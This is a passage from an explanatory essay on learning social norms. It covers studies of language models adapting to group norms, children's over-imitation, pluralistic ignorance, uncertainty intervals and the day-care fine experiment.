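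These norms are less unfamiliar to a model than "drendal" is. It may well have read chats like this one, but it can't know in advance which style this group expects.

Jacniacki and Bilski ran 1,000 chats with each of six models. They measured repair as how often a model apologized, backed down or changed its style within three turns of a sanction. To measure adaptation, they took each chat in which the model broke the norm and recorded how many examples of the norm it had seen before its first violation and what share of its later actions were also violations. If the model was learning from the examples, the two numbers should be negatively correlated.

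| Model | Repair after a sanction | Correlation of earlier examples with later violations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.3% | −0.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.7% | −0.24 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.9% | −0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 65.7% | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.3% | −0.02 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 57.6% | 0.01 |

The models made repairs 80% of the time after direct criticism but only 61% after mockery. Newcomers to a café may also find mockery hard to read. A repair shows that the model noticed someone's displeasure, but not that it understood the cause. Because an apology counts as a repair, an assistant that apologizes whenever anyone objects would score well without learning the norm.

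The correlations are statistically significant for the first two models and indistinguishable from zero for the other four, which suggests that the stronger models made some use of the examples. But a model that first breaks the norm late in a chat has been given more examples by then, and it may have broken the norm late because the norm was easy to follow in that chat. Jacniacki and Bilski designed some chats to include earlier examples and others to leave them out, and comparing the two kinds directly would give better evidence.

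Their most useful idea was to test norms in opposing pairs. For example, one group might expect people to use first names, while another expects titles. On average, the models complied with norms of informal address 99% of the time and with norms of formal address 64% of the time. They also complied more often when the group wanted written replies (97%) than when it wanted quick reactions (83%), and when it wanted full answers (91%) rather than brief ones (82%).

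All six models had more trouble with formal address than with informal, by 27 to 44 percentage points. A test that used only the informal groups would have made them look like excellent learners, though they may have been chatting in their usual way. The groups' example either was too weak to overcome the models' strong expectation of informality or did not affect their choice of words.

Gemini 3 Flash, another language model, wrote the scenarios, played all the other characters and judged the results. Jacniacki and Bilski warn that it may favor Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from the same family. Gemini 3 Flash may also have gotten some of the norms wrong. If so, it would have made the characters enforce the wrong rule and scored the newcomer by that same rule, so the scores would not show the error.

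An audit found that characters broke their own norm in only 2.1% of the chats, and that the newcomer's violations nearly always drew some sanction. The kind of sanction matched the plan in about 72% of the chats with violations, which makes the comparison between criticism and mockery less certain. The audit also relied on Gemini 3 Flash, so it can't rule out errors that the model makes consistently. People would have to read a sample of the chats to check for those.

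### A debate with a secret entry rule

Wynn and colleagues gave the newcomer a practical reason to learn the norm. The newcomer, a small Gemma 3 model, must answer difficult multiple-choice exam questions. Two other agents, both running on GPT-5 Nano, know the norm and discuss the same questions. They share their reasoning if the newcomer's message complies with the norm, and otherwise reply only "No response." The agents discuss each of the 50 questions for three rounds. The newcomer only watches at first, then takes part more and more often.

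The 48 norms concern the form of a message. One requires a lightning-bolt symbol, another the invented word "klomble" at the end, and a third the word "true" exactly twice.

In the simplest setup, the newcomer had a record of its last ten discussions and nothing else. It rarely followed the norm, even when the researchers used Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model, and it got fewer than 30% of the exam questions right. They then added a second step, in which a language model edits the newcomer's draft before the others see it. They tried four versions of this step, which they call normative modules:

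- Direct Edit shows the model transcripts of the other agents and asks it to make the draft consistent with them.
- Infer + Edit asks the model to describe the norm in a sentence or two, and then to edit the draft to fit the description.
- Contrastive asks the model to compare messages that follow the norm with messages from the newcomer that drew a refusal.
- Theory of Mind keeps notes on what each agent seems to believe about the norm and how it enforces it.

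All of these versions helped, but how much depended on the model doing the editing. With Gemma 4 31B, newcomers followed the norm 69% of the time on average, compared with about 35% for both Qwen3 8B and GPT-5 Nano. Direct Edit worked best, at 61% across the three models, although it is the only version that does not involve working out a rule. Infer + Edit reached 63% with Gemma 4 31B but only 12% with GPT-5 Nano and 6% with Qwen3 8B. A weak model that misdescribes the norm will then edit the draft to fit the wrong description.

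Wynn and colleagues conclude that language models need a dedicated component for learning norms. The comparison doesn't quite establish this, because the prompts also differ in what they tell the newcomer. The Infer + Edit prompt says that the other agents follow a certain criterion and become unhelpful when someone else doesn't. The simplest setup just lists past discussions, and its general instructions tell the newcomer to look for constructive ways to restart a stalled conversation. Knowing that a rule exists solves a large part of the problem. Adding that information to the simplest setup would show how much the dedicated component contributes.

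*NormGym* gives some reason to think the information matters. It prompts the agent for a belief about the norm at every step, and Opus 5, with no special component, succeeded in over half the episodes. However, the two tasks are too different to compare directly.

Some norms were much harder than others. Newcomers complied 61% of the time when they only had to insert a symbol or phrase, but 32% when they had to control the whole message. They complied with norms requiring at least a certain number of words in 42% of cases, and with norms requiring an exact number in 17%. Not all noncompliance is a failure to learn, since a model can infer that it must write "true" exactly twice and still miscount.

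### Copying what nobody requires

Direct Edit's success does not show whether the newcomers had learned a norm or were only copying a style. To find out, Wynn and colleagues gave individual agents harmless habits in addition to the norm, such as putting a star in messages or using the word "side". No agent refused to talk to a newcomer that left these out.

The newcomers copied the habits too. In one run, the norm required a lightning bolt. The Theory of Mind module's description of the norm included the bolt, but it also required a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". In another run, the norm required a star, but the Contrastive module described the "velmish" habit instead. The setups that followed the norm most reliably also tended to copy the most habits. The two modules that take sanctions into account copied somewhat less, but still a good deal.

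Evidence to separate the norm from habit was available in principle, because both of the other agents followed the norm but only one of them had any given habit. By Tan and Ong's reasoning, behavior that people share is more likely to be a norm than behavior unique to one of them.

A cautious newcomer may be sensible to copy everything. Suppose she thinks there is only a 5% chance that the star is required. Adding it does her no harm, while leaving it out might get her excluded, so she adds it even though she has correctly judged it to be a habit. To learn whether she can tell requirements from habits, an experimenter has to give her a strong reason not to copy everything.

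Wynn and colleagues did this by limiting messages to 200 words and giving the other agents long-winded habits. One opened its answers with a Shakespearean sonnet, and another wrote a series of alliterative sentences from A to Z. The newcomers and their modules knew about the word limit, so they had a clear reason to avoid these habits. Most of them copied no less, however, and got worse at both following the norm and answering the exam. With Gemma 4 31B, previously the best of the editing models, both scores fell by more than half.

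The researchers infer that the models went on copying until they had no room left for the answer or the norm. This explanation fits the results, but a model struggling to shorten a message might also delete the lightning bolt along with everything else. Counting how many sonnets the newcomers wrote would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Are children more selective?

Children also copy actions that obviously achieve nothing, such as tapping a box before opening it. Psychologists call this over-imitation. Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues reviewed a decade of research on it in *‘Over-imitation’* and describe it as flexible and usually functional. One explanation is that children take the pointless action to be a norm. Wynn and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Keupp and co-authors in which preschoolers copied fewer useless actions when copying meant a material loss. Wynn and colleagues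 think language models lack this selectivity.

However, children don't always give up an action that loses them rewards. In *Children's distinct drive to reproduce costly rituals*, Zhao, Fong and colleagues (2023) gave 93 children aged four to six a minute to drop tokens into a tube. The higher they filled it, the more stickers they won. Some children first watched an adult arrange the tokens on the floor in three identical diamonds, alternating black and white and naming each color, before putting them in the tube. Others watched an adult put the tokens straight into the tube, but very slowly. Both demonstrations earned the adult a single sticker. Over three attempts, a child who copied exactly would win 3 stickers, while one who ignored the demonstration could win 12.

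The children who had seen the slow version ignored it and collected the maximum reward, while those who had seen the diamonds copied them faithfully and gave up stickers to do it. The children seem to have responded to whether the action looked like a ritual, with repeated and orderly steps, and not only to the reward they would lose by copying it.

Writing a sonnet before every answer looks more like the diamonds than like moving slowly, so a child in the debate might have copied it too. The models' willingness to take on a burdensome, useless habit therefore doesn't by itself set them apart from children. Children also drop a burdensome action when it seems merely inefficient, and Wynn and colleagues did not find this in the models. But most of the burdensome habits in the debate were formal patterns, such as numbered sections or a timeline, so the models had little opportunity to show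 it.

The models had evidence that the children lacked. They could see that another member of the group skipped the sonnet and was still welcome. The children had only one adult to watch, and nobody reacted to what the children did.

### Why one model coped with a distracting habit

GPT-5.6 Sol did much better in a similar check in *NormGym*. The researchers took eight norms on which the model had always succeeded and gave all the other agents an extra, unpunished habit. These agents all left by the same door when the norm concerned how to move, and paused after every step when it concerned doors, seats or other spaces. The model kept its perfect score on six of the eight norms.

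It did worse on the two that forbade using a particular door. In one, it interpreted the pauses as customers queueing and giving way to each other, and missed the rule.

One possible reason for the better result is that GPT-5.6 Sol is far more capable than the models that edited the newcomers' messages in the debate. But within the debate, the models that followed norms better also copied more habits, so greater ability doesn't automatically make a model more selective.

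The visibility of the sanctions probably matters too. A red X appears immediately after a single move, which leaves few candidates for the offense. "No response." applies to an entire message, which might have the wrong length, opening, vocabulary or punctuation. A reply is just as ambiguous. If a newcomer adds a lightning bolt, a star and "velmish" all at once and then gets a reply, it can't tell which of them was needed unless it tries leaving out one at a time. Wynn and colleagues suggest that future systems should similarly ask whether a message would have met with the same reaction without a certain feature.

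The two tests also differ in that copying the star has no drawback, whereas copying the pause after every step nearly doubles the length of a journey.

Finally, the two tests measure different things. Wynn and colleagues count every copied habit as an error, whereas the café check counts only whether the newcomer completes its errand without a violation. A model that imitated every pause could still pass the café check. The researchers report that GPT-5.6 Sol never named the habit as the norm, which is better evidence that it understood the situation. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) raises a related objection, that studies of norms emerging in groups of language models often count matching behavior as a norm without measuring what the agents expect of one another.

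The eight norms were also the easiest for the model. Researchers could separate these explanations by putting GPT-5.6 Sol in the debate, or by replacing the red X in the café with a vaguer reaction that comes several steps later.

None of the three studies includes GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google introduced in September 2026. These models may well score higher in the café, but they could do so just by recovering faster from their own violations. It would be worth testing separately whether they learn more from watching other people.

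## What can behavior and sanctions not settle?

A better model may learn more from the same evidence, but if two explanations predict exactly the same behavior and sanctions, neither a better model nor more observation can distinguish them. The learner then needs a different kind of evidence or an assumption.

### Wants and ways of planning

Ng and Russell (2000) pointed out that many reward functions can explain the same behavior. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann describe a worse version of this problem, which arises because people don't plan perfectly.

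They represent a person as a pair (p, R). The reward function R is what the person wants, and the planner p is any procedure that turns wants into behavior. A pair fits if p(R) is what the person actually does. Suppose a customer always leaves the café by the back. All of these pairs fit:

- He wants to leave by the back, and his planner picks the action with the highest reward.
- He wants to leave by the front, and his planner picks the action with the lowest reward.
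- He has no wants at all, and his planner sends him out by the back regardless.

Because a planner can be any procedure, some planner always connects a given reward function to a given behavior. So even an observer who knew what the customer would do in every possible situation could not tell from that alone what he wants.

Preferring simple explanations doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Pairs like the three above are among the simplest, because a few extra instructions can construct them from the behavior itself. A realistic account of someone's wants and biases takes a longer program. There is also another account of about the same length in which the person wants the opposite and plans to get the opposite of what he wants. (The argument requires a "reasonable" programming language,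 which they don't define exactly.) They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they plan, which observation alone cannot supply. "Normative" here does not refer to social norms.

Sanctions also fit opposite explanations. A regular who hisses at everyone who leaves by the front might want people not to leave that way, or might want them to. The second explanation sounds absurd only because we already know that a hiss expresses disapproval. Designers usually give their programs this knowledge by telling them which events count as punishments.

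### Three explanations for one back door

Most confusion about norms is less extreme, and further evidence can often clear it up. If nearly every customer leaves by the back, the cause may be a norm, a shared dislike of the front door, or a front door that sticks. Comparing individuals, as Tan and Ong do, can't distinguish these causes, because each affects everyone alike.

Other observations would separate them, and some of these require somebody to change something:

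| Test | If there is a norm | If everyone dislikes the door | If the door sticks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone tries the front door in a full café | It opens and onlookers object | It opens and nobody objects | It doesn't open |
| A customer leaves with nobody watching | He is more likely to use the front | He uses the back | He uses the back |
| The owner repairs the door | Nothing changes | Nothing changes | People start using the front |
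| The owner stops the draft that people dislike | Nothing changes | People start using the front | Nothing changes |

Suppose the three explanations start out equally probable, and an unwatched customer leaves by the front 40% of the time if there is a norm and 5% otherwise. Seeing one such customer leave by the front raises the probability of a norm from 33% to 80%, while seeing him leave by the back lowers it to 24%.

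This test assumes that people follow a norm less closely when nobody is watching. A customer who would feel guilty about using the front door uses the back door even when he is alone, so he behaves just like someone who dislikes the front door.

Economists run into the same ambiguity in survey data. In *Estimating Social Norm Complementarities*, La Ferrara, Lim and Viviano (2026) model the appeal of following a norm as depending partly on how many others follow it. They show that this social effect can be written either as a penalty for deviating or as a reward for conforming. Suppose 80% of customers leave by the back, and the social effect has a strength of 1. In the penalty version, leaving by the front brings a penalty of 0.8 and leaving by the back brings none. In the reward version, leaving by the back brings a reward of 0.8 and leaving by the front brings none. The gap is 0.8 either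 way, so both versions predict the same choices. We therefore can't tell from which door people use whether they fear a frown or hope to share a taxi. We might be able to if they could also stay at home, since frowns would keep people away and taxis would attract them.

La Ferrara and colleagues studied whether child marriage and female genital cutting reinforce each other in Sierra Leone and Nigeria. Both practices could be common in the same places for many reasons, so the researchers used the countries' bans on child marriage as an outside change. They found that the two practices reinforce each other, strongly in Sierra Leone and more weakly in Nigeria. This result holds only if the bans changed the appeal of child marriage without directly changing the appeal of cutting, after accounting for other differences. If a government had campaigned against both practices when it introduced the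 ban, the researchers could mistake the campaign's effect for a link between them.

### When everybody obeys

A learner that relies on sanctions needs people to break the rules, so stricter enforcement can reduce its evidence of enforcement by deterring violations. If a share v of customers violate a norm and onlookers react to a share r of the violations, a newcomer who watches n exits can expect to see n × v × r sanctions. Suppose 1% of customers violate the norm by leaving by the front, and the regulars hiss at half of them. The newcomer then hears about one hiss in 200 exits. If the regulars begin to hiss at every violation, and violations fall to 0.1% as a result, she hears about one in 1,000.

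If everyone complies, she sees no sanctions and can't tell whether leaving by the front would get her banned, earn her a raised eyebrow or pass without comment. Compliance alone led the orchard learner to infer rules about situations that never arose. A network that keeps training on recent sanctions may also forget a norm it had learned.

The regulars may not know either. If they all gradually stop minding if someone uses the front door, but nobody ever does, none of them will find out that the others no longer mind.

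The newcomer can get the missing evidence by breaking the supposed rule herself. Suppose using the front door would save her a minute per visit, a hiss would bother her as much as losing ten minutes, and a single attempt would settle the question. She is 90% sure that there is a norm. If she expects to make 100 visits, trying the front door has a 10% chance of saving her 100 minutes, an average gain of 10 minutes. It also has a 90% chance of a net loss of 9 minutes, an average loss of 8.1, so the experiment is just worthwhile. If she expects to make only 50 visits, it isn't. When no newcomer plans to stay long, they can all go on mistaking a habit for a norm indefinitely.

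*NormGym* avoids this difficulty by including at least one agent that ignores the norm. Its scores are therefore weak evidence of how a language model would do in a community where everyone complies, especially since the models learned so little from compliance.

### Enforcing what few people believe in

Even plentiful sanctions may not show what people think. In what psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, most people privately hold one opinion but wrongly believe that most others hold the opposite one. The café's regulars might all be happy for people to use the front door, but hiss at those who do because each thinks the others expect it, and the hissing reinforces that belief.

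*Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* (Schroeder and Prentice, 1998) describes several such findings from American campuses. In 1986, Perkins and Berkowitz asked students to choose the statement about drinking that best matched their own view. Almost two-thirds chose a moderate one, which accepted getting drunk occasionally if it didn't interfere with grades or responsibilities, and fewer than 20% chose either of two more permissive statements. But when asked about the general attitude on campus, over 60% chose one of the permissive statements.

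Prentice and Miller found in 1993 that students in all four years of college rated themselves as less comfortable with campus drinking than both the average student and their own friends. Students as a group can't be less comfortable than the average student, so if they answered honestly, they were misjudging one another. They also overestimated how uniform the others' views were. Over time, the men's private attitudes moved toward the position they mistakenly attributed to everyone else, which shows how a false belief about what a group thinks can become more accurate.

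Schroeder and Prentice tested whether exposing the mistake would weaken the norm. At Princeton, 452 first-year students attended a discussion about either the evidence that students misjudge each other's attitudes toward alcohol or how to make responsible decisions about drinking as an individual. Four to six months later, students who had discussed the misjudgments reported drinking significantly less than the others. The results suggested that they felt less pressure to follow the norm. However, only some of the students completed the follow-up, and the study relied on self-reports of drinking.

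The best numbers come from *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020), a study of married men aged 18 to 35 in Saudi Arabia. The researchers brought together 500 men in Riyadh in groups from the same area, and the average participant knew about half the others in his group. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. On average, they guessed that 63% of their group would agree, and 72% of the men guessed too low.

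The researchers then told half of the men how their group had answered. Each man chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men who were told, 32.0% chose the service, compared with 23.5% of the others. Three to five months later, 16.2% of the wives of men who were told had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 5.8% of the other wives. The share who had such a job was 9.4%, compared with 7.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

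In a separate national survey of about 1,500 men, 82% supported women working outside the home and 92% underestimated that support. Although 43% had a wife who worked, only 4% had a wife who worked outside the home. A machine that watched these households might infer a norm against outside jobs. That inference might be correct, because men who expected disapproval were less willing to help their wives look for such jobs. But the machine would be wrong if it assumed that most men agreed with the norm. Men who rarely discussed the subject with friends and relatives were the most mistaken, so a machine that also listened to everyday conversation might still make this mistake.

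The survey has limits, because a man can think that women should be allowed to work outside the home and still prefer that his own wife didn't. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* largely replicated the underestimation among students at a university in Riyadh, but found markedly different patterns on three questions about how women's work affects the family. Bursztyn and colleagues measured opinions and expectations rather than sanctions, so their results don't show how often people would have criticized a man whose wife took an outside job. If nobody would have objected, then by the definition used here, the men were obeying a norm that no longer existed.

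A gap between private and perceived opinion may reflect a real difference between groups rather than pluralistic ignorance. *The Illusion of Disapproval*, a study of attitudes toward tattooed teachers, reports that the share of secondary school students with a positive attitude was 70 percentage points higher than the share who thought teachers had one. But teachers might really be less positive than students. Among practicing teachers, who were judging their own profession, the gap was only 12 points.

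A learner can sometimes detect the problem from behavior. If each regular ignores front-door exits when he is alone with the customer but hisses when other regulars are present, he is probably hissing for their benefit. But he would do the same if he agreed with the norm and wanted credit for enforcing it. The easiest way to find out whether the regulars agree with the norm is to poll them anonymously.

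### Who gets hissed at

Suppose that over a month 100 students and 100 old regulars leave the café by the front, and onlookers hiss at 40 of the students and 2 of the regulars. We then train a classifier on these exits as Vinitsky and colleagues trained theirs, giving punished and unpunished events equal total weight. If the classifier can tell students from regulars, it will score a student's exit at 0.71 and a regular's at 0.07. Any score above 0.5 counts as disapproved, so the classifier treats using the front door as against the rules for students but not for regulars.

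That may be true, or the rule may bind everyone and the regulars get away with breaking it. There may also be no rule about doors, and the onlookers may just dislike students. The newcomer can test this last explanation by watching how people treat students who leave by the back. If they hiss at those students just as often, the choice of door doesn't explain the hissing.

It is harder to tell a rule for students from a rule for everyone that people enforce only against students, because both lead to the same hisses. Whether regulars comply may help. If most of them take the long way by the back, even though nobody would hiss at them for using the front, they probably think the rule applies to them. But regulars who know they won't be punished may stop complying, which would remove this evidence too.

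At that point, it is debatable whether any difference remains. If a norm is a classification that people back up with their reactions, a rule that nobody enforces against regulars doesn't cover regulars. Yet a student who complains that the hissing is unfair means that the same rule should apply to everyone. To understand her complaint, a learner has to know the reasons people give for the rule. If the regulars say, for example, that the front door lets in cold air, that reason applies to them as much as to her.

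Radkani and colleagues' model allows for a punisher's grudges, and an observer can often identify a biased punisher by comparing him with others. This is much harder when the whole community shares the bias. Uneven attention has a similar effect even if nobody is biased. If the staff can see the front door only from one end of the counter, they will mostly catch people who leave while someone is standing at that end. If nobody stands there at busy times, a learner that assumes onlookers see every violation might conclude that customers are allowed to use the front door then.

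### Libraries, boardrooms and the value of an interval

Norms vary with the situation and with people's roles. Leibo and colleagues give the examples of loud speech, which may be welcome outdoors but rude in a cinema, and of acts that are proper for a judge but not for a litigant. They also note that norms can change rapidly. A learner that combines evidence from two places, or from before and after a change, may infer a rule that nobody follows.

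A single probability can hide this problem. If a newcomer says there is a 50% chance that customers are allowed to leave by the front, she may have seen no evidence or a great deal of evidence pointing both ways. Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, separate the two cases by giving each norm an interval [α, β]. The interval comes from Dempster-Shafer theory, which combines uncertain evidence without requiring a prior. The lower end, α, is the support for the norm, 1 − β is the support against it, and β − α is what the evidence leaves open. Each norm also belongs to a context, so talking in a library and talking in a boardroom have separate intervals.

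The learner starts at [0, 1] and moves both ends a little with every observation. In a simplified version where each observation is a clear yes (e = 1) or no (e = 0) and has a weight of 0.1, the update is

α_new = 0.9 × α + 0.1 × e and β_new = 0.9 × β + 0.1 × e.

The table applies this to the claim that customers may leave by the front. The mixed cases alternate between yes and no, starting with yes.

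| Evidence | Interval | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| None | [0, 1] | 0.50 |
| 10 observations, half of them yes | [0.31, 0.66] | 0.48 |
| 50 observations, half of them yes | [0.47, 0.48] | 0.47 |
| 10 observations, all yes | [0.65, 1] | 0.83 |

The first three midpoints are nearly the same, but the width of each interval shows how much evidence there is. A newcomer with the interval [0, 1] should keep watching. One with [0.47, 0.48] already has plenty of evidence, and should ask whether people disagree or whether she has mixed up two situations. A Bayesian learner can make the same distinction if it keeps a whole distribution over the share of people who permit the act. After 50 evenly divided observations, a learner that started with no preference would put that share between about 37% and 63%. The interval method's advantage is that it doesn't require choosing a starting distribution.

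Sarathy and colleagues tested their method with survey answers from people who looked at pictures of everyday scenes and judged which actions were permitted in each. A simulated agent received these answers one at a time as it moved from a library into a boardroom. In the survey, 42% of people said that talking was permitted in the library, and the agent's interval for it was [0.27, 0.64]. The agent had no data on using computers in the boardroom, so its interval for that action stayed at [0, 1].

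Near the boardroom door, a second agent was unsure whether it was in the boardroom or the library, so it counted what it learned there toward both. Since everyone agreed that talking was permitted in the boardroom, the agent's interval for talking in the library rose to [0.57, 0.78]. This is narrower than the first agent's interval but doesn't contain the true figure of 42%. The method counts misplaced evidence as additional evidence, which made the agent more certain but less accurate.

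The intervals don't show whether a norm has changed, either. In the simplified version, ten yeses followed by five noes give [0.38, 0.59], and fifteen alternating answers, starting with no, give [0.37, 0.57]. The intervals are almost the same, although the first community has probably just banned the front door and the second can't agree about it. To tell them apart, the learner would have to remember the order of events.

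The method can also lead a learner to infer that someone endorses a norm when his behavior has another explanation. Sarathy and colleagues say that a learner can take a person who is quiet in a library as endorsing a norm of quiet, but he may have nobody to talk to, or he may keep quiet only because he thinks everyone else wants him to.

### What each method has to assume

Researchers get past these gaps by making assumptions, which differ from one family of methods to another.

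| What is unclear | Assumption that settles it | Methods that make it | Error if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the cause is a norm, a shared taste or an obstacle | The learner knows what people want and what they are able to do | Inverse planning and inverse constrained reinforcement learning | It takes a taste or a stuck door for a rule |
| Whether a rule that nobody breaks exists | People would act differently without the rule | Bayesian rule induction from compliance | It turns habits into rules |
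| What people would punish | Someone keeps breaking the rule in view of others | Log mining and classifiers trained on sanctions | It misses the rule or forgets it |
| Whether people agree with the norm | Public behavior reflects private opinion | Belief intervals, when the evidence is behavior | It reports an unpopular rule as the general view |
| Whom the norm binds | Onlookers react to everyone's violations alike | Log mining, odds updating and classifiers trained on sanctions | It learns who gets punished instead of what is forbidden |
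| Where the norm applies | The learner can recognize the situation | Belief intervals | It blends the norms of two places |
| Whether the norm still holds | Norms stay the same while the learner watches, and afterward | Most Bayesian rule induction and frozen classifiers | It keeps to the old norm |

Combining methods helps only where their assumptions differ. A learner that uses both compliance and sanctions can check whether a common behavior is only a habit by seeing whether anyone objects when someone departs from it. But onlookers who hiss only at students would mislead both log mining and a sanction classifier.

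### If people can do it, why not machines?

People also learn norms from incomplete evidence, and most of them manage well enough. Strong prior beliefs about what people want and what their norms tend to be like might therefore be all a machine needs. Armstrong and Mindermann's result partly supports this. They point out that people often agree about who is behaving irrationally, and infer that people must share assumptions they couldn't have learned from observation alone. If so, a machine with similar assumptions could rule out the mirror-image customer as easily as people do.

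When two explanations predict the same evidence, a prior can favor one but can't test it. A learner that starts out considering a norm nine times as likely as a sticking door will stay 90% sure of a norm, however many people it sees leave by the back door. That is a sensible bet if nine out of ten such cafés have a norm, but the learner can't tell from its table whether it is in the tenth. A prior is also least reliable in a community unlike those it came from. The language models in group chats, for instance, often stayed informal among people who expected formal address.

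People have evidence about norms beyond what they see others do and punish. The newcomer can try the front door or ask a regular why everyone uses the back. Parents and colleagues explain many rules before anyone breaks them. A machine that can only watch has less evidence than she does, and giving it her priors would not make up for that.

People don't always get the answer right either. They mostly need to know how to avoid trouble, which depends little on whether others believe in a rule or only think that everyone else does. The men in Riyadh lived among the people whose opinions they were guessing and knew roughly half of the others in the room, but most of them still guessed too low.

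## Does a learner that has inferred a norm then follow it?

A learner can know a norm without having a reason to follow it. After a year of visits, the café's newcomer knows that people leave by the back, but one wet evening, with nobody else in the room, she leaves by the front. Designers of norm-learning programs therefore have to supply the reason separately, and they have done so in several ways.

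### Where the motive comes from

The orchard agents have a built-in motive to follow norms, in the form of a penalty for breaking a norm they believe in, even if no other agent sees them. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that an agent could also learn this motive by trial and error, even if it infers the norms themselves by reasoning.

The berry agents get extra reward only for punishing others, so the threat of being shot has to keep them planting. That threat would be weak if others had to catch an idler in the act, but an idler's grey color identifies it afterward. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to meeting a child with chocolate all over his face, whom you can scold without having seen him steal the cookie.

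The trial-and-error agents in *NormGym* lost points for each violation. Language models are already somewhat inclined to comply, presumably because they were trained to follow instructions, and GPT-5.6 Sol mostly obeyed a norm once it was told what the norm was. But that café marks every violation, so the result doesn't show how the model would behave unobserved.

### When breaking a norm pays

Suppose that violating a norm gains a learner 1 unit and that being punished costs it 5. Let q be the chance of punishment, b the learner's confidence that the norm exists, and C its built-in cost of breaking a norm. It comes out ahead by violating if

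1 > 5 × q + b × C.

The table gives the net gain from a violation for three learners that are certain of the norm (b = 1).

| Chance of punishment | No built-in cost | Built-in cost of 0.6 | Built-in cost of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.4 | −0.5 |
| 10% | 0.5 | −0.1 | −1.0 |
| 20% | 0 | −0.6 | −1.5 |
| 50% | −1.5 | −2.1 | −3.0 |

Suppose a learner gains 1 unit of reward by breaking a norm and loses 5 units if it is punished. If only the penalty deters it, it will break the norm whenever the chance of punishment is below 20%, however well it knows the norm. A built-in aversion to violations, equivalent to losing 0.6 units, lowers that threshold to 8%. If the aversion is above 1 unit, the learner follows the norm even when there is no chance of punishment.

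Knowing more about when violations are punished can make the first learner break the norm more often. Suppose onlookers punish 50% of violations by day and 6% in the evening, or 28% overall. A learner that knows only the overall figure always complies, while one that has worked out the pattern breaks the norm every evening.

Whether a learner with a built-in penalty follows a norm depends on how confident it is that the norm exists. If the penalty is 1.5 and nobody is watching, the learner complies once it is at least 67% sure. It may keep obeying a norm that doesn't exist, whereas a learner without the penalty may discover the mistake the first time it risks breaking the supposed norm.

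All three learners behave identically in a busy café where onlookers punish half of all violations, so telling which kind one has built also requires testing it where punishment is unlikely.

### A fine that made parents later

People don't always respond to penalties as this sum predicts. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) provides the best-known counterexample, from a study of ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel. The centers closed at 4 p.m., but parents often came late, and a teacher had to wait with the children. The parents' contract did not mention any consequence for lateness.

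For four weeks, the researchers only counted late pickups. Six randomly chosen centers then announced a fine of 10 shekels per child for arriving at least ten minutes late, while the other four changed nothing. The fine was small, since parents paid 1,400 shekels a month for each child and a babysitter earned 15 to 20 an hour. After twelve weeks, the six centers dropped the fine without explanation. The table shows the average number of late pickups per center per week, calculated from the published figures.

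| Period | Six centers with the fine | Four centers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–8, first month of the fine | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Weeks 5–16, whole period of the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Late pickups doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. Parents could not have expected to go unnoticed, because the centers routinely recorded who came late.

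One of Gneezy and Rustichini's two main explanations is that the fine gave parents information. Before the fine, parents didn't know what would happen if they were late too often, and the center might have expelled their child. When it announced a modest fine instead, they concluded that this was the worst it would do, and they still believed this after the fine ended.

The other explanation is that the fine changed what lateness meant. Parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a kindness that they shouldn't abuse. Once it had a price, they felt free to buy as much as they liked. To explain why they didn't start restraining themselves again, the researchers add another norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity." They admit that needing three norms to explain three facts is not ideal.

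Suppose being late is worth 15 shekels to a father. On the information account, he starts out fearing a 2% chance of an expulsion that he would count as a loss of 1,000, so he expects to lose 20 and comes on time. The fine replaces that fear with a certain loss of 10, so he comes late. On the other account, he starts out with guilt that he counts as a loss of 20, and the fine replaces the guilt. The fine lowers the penalty he expects on the first account and his built-in cost on the second, but his behavior is the same on both.

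The researchers could not rule out either explanation. A study could test them by promising parents from the start that no child will be expelled for a late pickup. If fear of expulsion keeps parents punctual, these parents would already be coming late before any fine, and introducing one should reduce lateness. If guilt keeps them punctual, a fine should still increase lateness.

In *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) repeated the experiment at ten centers over 18 weeks, recording each family separately. Late pickups again rose under the fine, and rose further after it ended. The increase was largest among the families that had been late most often at the outset. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020) found the opposite in an online survey, where participants who read about a similar situation expected to be late less often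 if there was a fine. There was also little sign that the fine displaced social motives. But people imagining a fine may not foresee that it would change how they feel about being late, so the survey is weaker evidence about actual parents than the two field studies.

The formula above adds a person's built-in reluctance to break a norm to the penalties for breaking it, so a new penalty can only make violations less attractive. If a fine can replace guilt, an observer who uses such a formula to interpret people will sometimes expect a fine to reduce violations when it increases them. If she has just arrived, she could also read the fine as evidence that the center takes punctuality seriously, whereas the parents seem to have concluded from it that lateness mattered less than they had thought.

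### Choosing by completing a pattern

So far, the learner has weighed gains against losses. Leibo and colleagues doubt that people usually decide this way. In their theory, each person has something like a language model in her head, already trained on her culture, and acts by predicting what someone like her would do. A decision goes roughly like this:

1. A description of what she sees enters a "global workspace", a kind of mental scratchpad.
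2. Relevant memories join it.
3. She answers a series of questions, such as what kind of situation this is, what kind of person she is, and what such a person does here. Each answer goes on the scratchpad and influences the next.
4. Her internal model continues the text, and she does what the continuation describes.
5. The whole episode goes into her memory and can influence later decisions.

The theory does not claim that people literally talk to themselves. The questions describe how the mind organizes information.

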